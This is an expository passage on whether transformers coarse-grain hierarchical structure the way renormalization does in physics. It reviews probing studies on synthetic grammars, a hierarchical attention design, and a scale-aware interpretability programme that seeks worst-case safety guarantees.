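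This resembles coarse-graining in what the vectors represent, but the number of vectors stays the same. All 16 positions keep a 128-number vector through all four layers, so tokens with a common ancestor can each hold their own copy of that ancestor. The transformer also doesn't have to follow the steps of belief propagation, which needs eight steps to fill in a symbol, four up the tree and four back down. Garnier-Brun and colleagues designed a four-layer transformer by hand that does the upward and downward steps at the same time by storing more numbers per token. Their design shows that four layers can be enough, but not that the trained model uses the same method.

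In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar order in 12-layer GPT models trained on more complicated synthetic grammars. Symbols closer to the root could be read only from deeper layers. They add that this doesn't show the layers could be trained one at a time, since training the deeper layers may help correct what the lower ones have learned. Stoudenmire's layer-by-layer algorithm has no such correction.

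### When the tree changes from sentence to sentence

Real sentences don't all have the same tree, and some have more than one possible tree. In "I saw him with the binoculars", the last three words can describe either the seeing or the man. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) trained transformers to predict the last token of sentences generated by a version of the random hierarchy model from earlier work with colleagues. Each symbol in this version can expand into two or three others, so three levels give sentences of 8 to 27 tokens and 1,872 possible tree shapes.

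When every sentence had the same tree, a three-layer transformer behaved much like a coarse-graining scheme. A probe could make the best prediction possible with one level of grammar by the first layer, two levels by the second, and all three by the third.

Varying the trees changed this. At first, a network couldn't distinguish a final group of three tokens from a final group of two. Parley calculated that this ambiguity should raise the loss from about 0.69 to 1.21, and the measured loss matched. The loss fell to about 0.69 when the network began to represent the symbol above the preceding group of three, which indicates where the final group starts.

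In the fully trained networks, the most abstract symbol that Parley probed became readable around the middle layer, and the second half of the network then used it to refine the prediction of the last token. This was true of both six-layer and twelve-layer networks, so a layer's number doesn't correspond to a fixed scale. Three-layer networks never reached the best possible loss on varying trees, and Parley suspects that at least four layers are necessary.

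Physicists' coarse-graining goes only from fine to coarse, but half of each of these networks goes from coarse back to fine. Computing the probability of a missing input in a tree tensor network also involves passing information up the tree and then back down. The transformer's layers seem to correspond to the steps of this calculation rather than to the layers of the tree.

Parley compares the result with studies of real language models, in which early layers tend to represent local information and late layers refine the output. The similarity is suggestive, but a network's layers could differ in this way without representing a tree. In the synthetic data, recovering the tree was the best way to predict the next token, so these experiments show that transformers can learn to coarse-grain when it improves their predictions. Real text also contains repeated names, quotations and facts from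 elsewhere, which don't fit a single tree. A model might process grammar roughly as Parley describes and use quite different methods for everything else.

### Building levels into attention

Kuang and colleagues build a hierarchy directly into attention. They divide the text into halves, quarters, eighths and so on. Every pair of tokens gets a basic score, plus an additional term if both are in the same half, another if both are in the same quarter, and so on for eight levels. Their language models compare the most distant pairs using 32 numbers and the closest using 64, whereas standard attention uses 64 for every pair. This cuts both the multiplications needed for the scores and the size of the stored keys by about 40%.

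They trained six-layer models of four widths on web text, one character at a time. At every width, the new attention reached a lower loss than standard attention for the same amount of computation. It also did better than attention restricted to a window of nearby tokens.

The gain is in efficiency, and nothing suggests that the models became easier to understand. The design doesn't merge tokens, so a sequence of 1,024 tokens remains 1,024 vectors. The extra terms vary how precisely a head can compare two tokens, but they don't show what it compares. The design also has the same weakness as a tree tensor network. Tokens 512 and 513 are neighbours, but they fall in different halves of the text, so they get only the basic score. Kuang and colleagues mention that blocks could follow paragraphs or documents instead, which would at least put the boundaries in more sensible places.

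### Renormalization as a research programme

If transformers do organise information by scale, interpretability tools could use this without turning the model into a tensor network. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research programme based on this idea. The paper distinguishes implicit renormalization, which a network performs during training or while processing an input, from explicit renormalization, which an analyst applies to the network afterwards.

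Their main example of implicit renormalization is a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in stages. At high noise levels only the overall composition is visible, and textures and edges appear as the noise falls, so the noise level serves as a scale. Language models have several candidates for a scale. One is how long a feature of the text lasts, since the topic and speaker stay the same over long stretches while grammar changes from word to word. Another is the size of patterns in the activations. These two scales can give different orderings.

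Sparse autoencoders can serve as a form of explicit renormalization. A small autoencoder might have one feature for scientists, and a larger one might split it into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The analyst sets the level of detail by choosing the size of the autoencoder. Greenspan and colleagues argue that this level should be no finer than the finest the network has learned. A finer tool may split features in ways that do not correspond to anything the network has learned.

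They want guarantees, or at least warning signs, about when an analyst can safely ignore fine detail. Physicists call a quantity irrelevant if its influence shrinks at larger scales, and under good conditions they can bound the error from leaving it out. A similar bound for neural networks would be valuable for safety, because a description that is accurate on average can miss a rare but dangerous behaviour. Suppose a direction in a model's activations is zero except on one input in a million, where it has length 100. Its mean square is only 0.01, so a method that keeps the directions with the largest average size could easily drop it, even though it might control the model's behaviour on that input. A worst-case guarantee would have to cover such directions.

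There are good reasons to doubt that the physics will carry over. Different ways of coarse-graining a network can give different descriptions, and discarded detail can't be recovered, so a coarse description that matches the network's behaviour isn't necessarily the right one. It is also unclear whether networks move from fine to coarse or the reverse. A classifier seems to move from fine to coarse as it reduces an image to a label, but training seems to add finer and finer structure, and Parley's networks do both within one forward pass. Physical renormalization also relies on mostly local interactions and wide gaps between scales. Attention isn't local, and a network may not have such gaps. For example, the features for "scientist" and "Einstein" may not differ in scale nearly as much as a magnet and an atom do.

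Greenspan and colleagues use renormalization as a source of questions to ask about any interpretability method: what scale it uses, what counts as nearby, and what is safe to leave out. They don't claim that neural networks are renormalizable in the strict sense, and they don't favor any single technique. Their examples of explicit methods include clustering neurons and keeping only the largest terms of a spectral decomposition, and they also allow for the block-by-block methods from which MERA descends.

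Tensor networks could still serve this programme as a test case. In a trained tree, researchers can calculate exactly how much of the tensor each truncation removes, then search for the inputs on which the output changes most. A proposed bound for transformers should at least hold for such trees, where researchers can check it.
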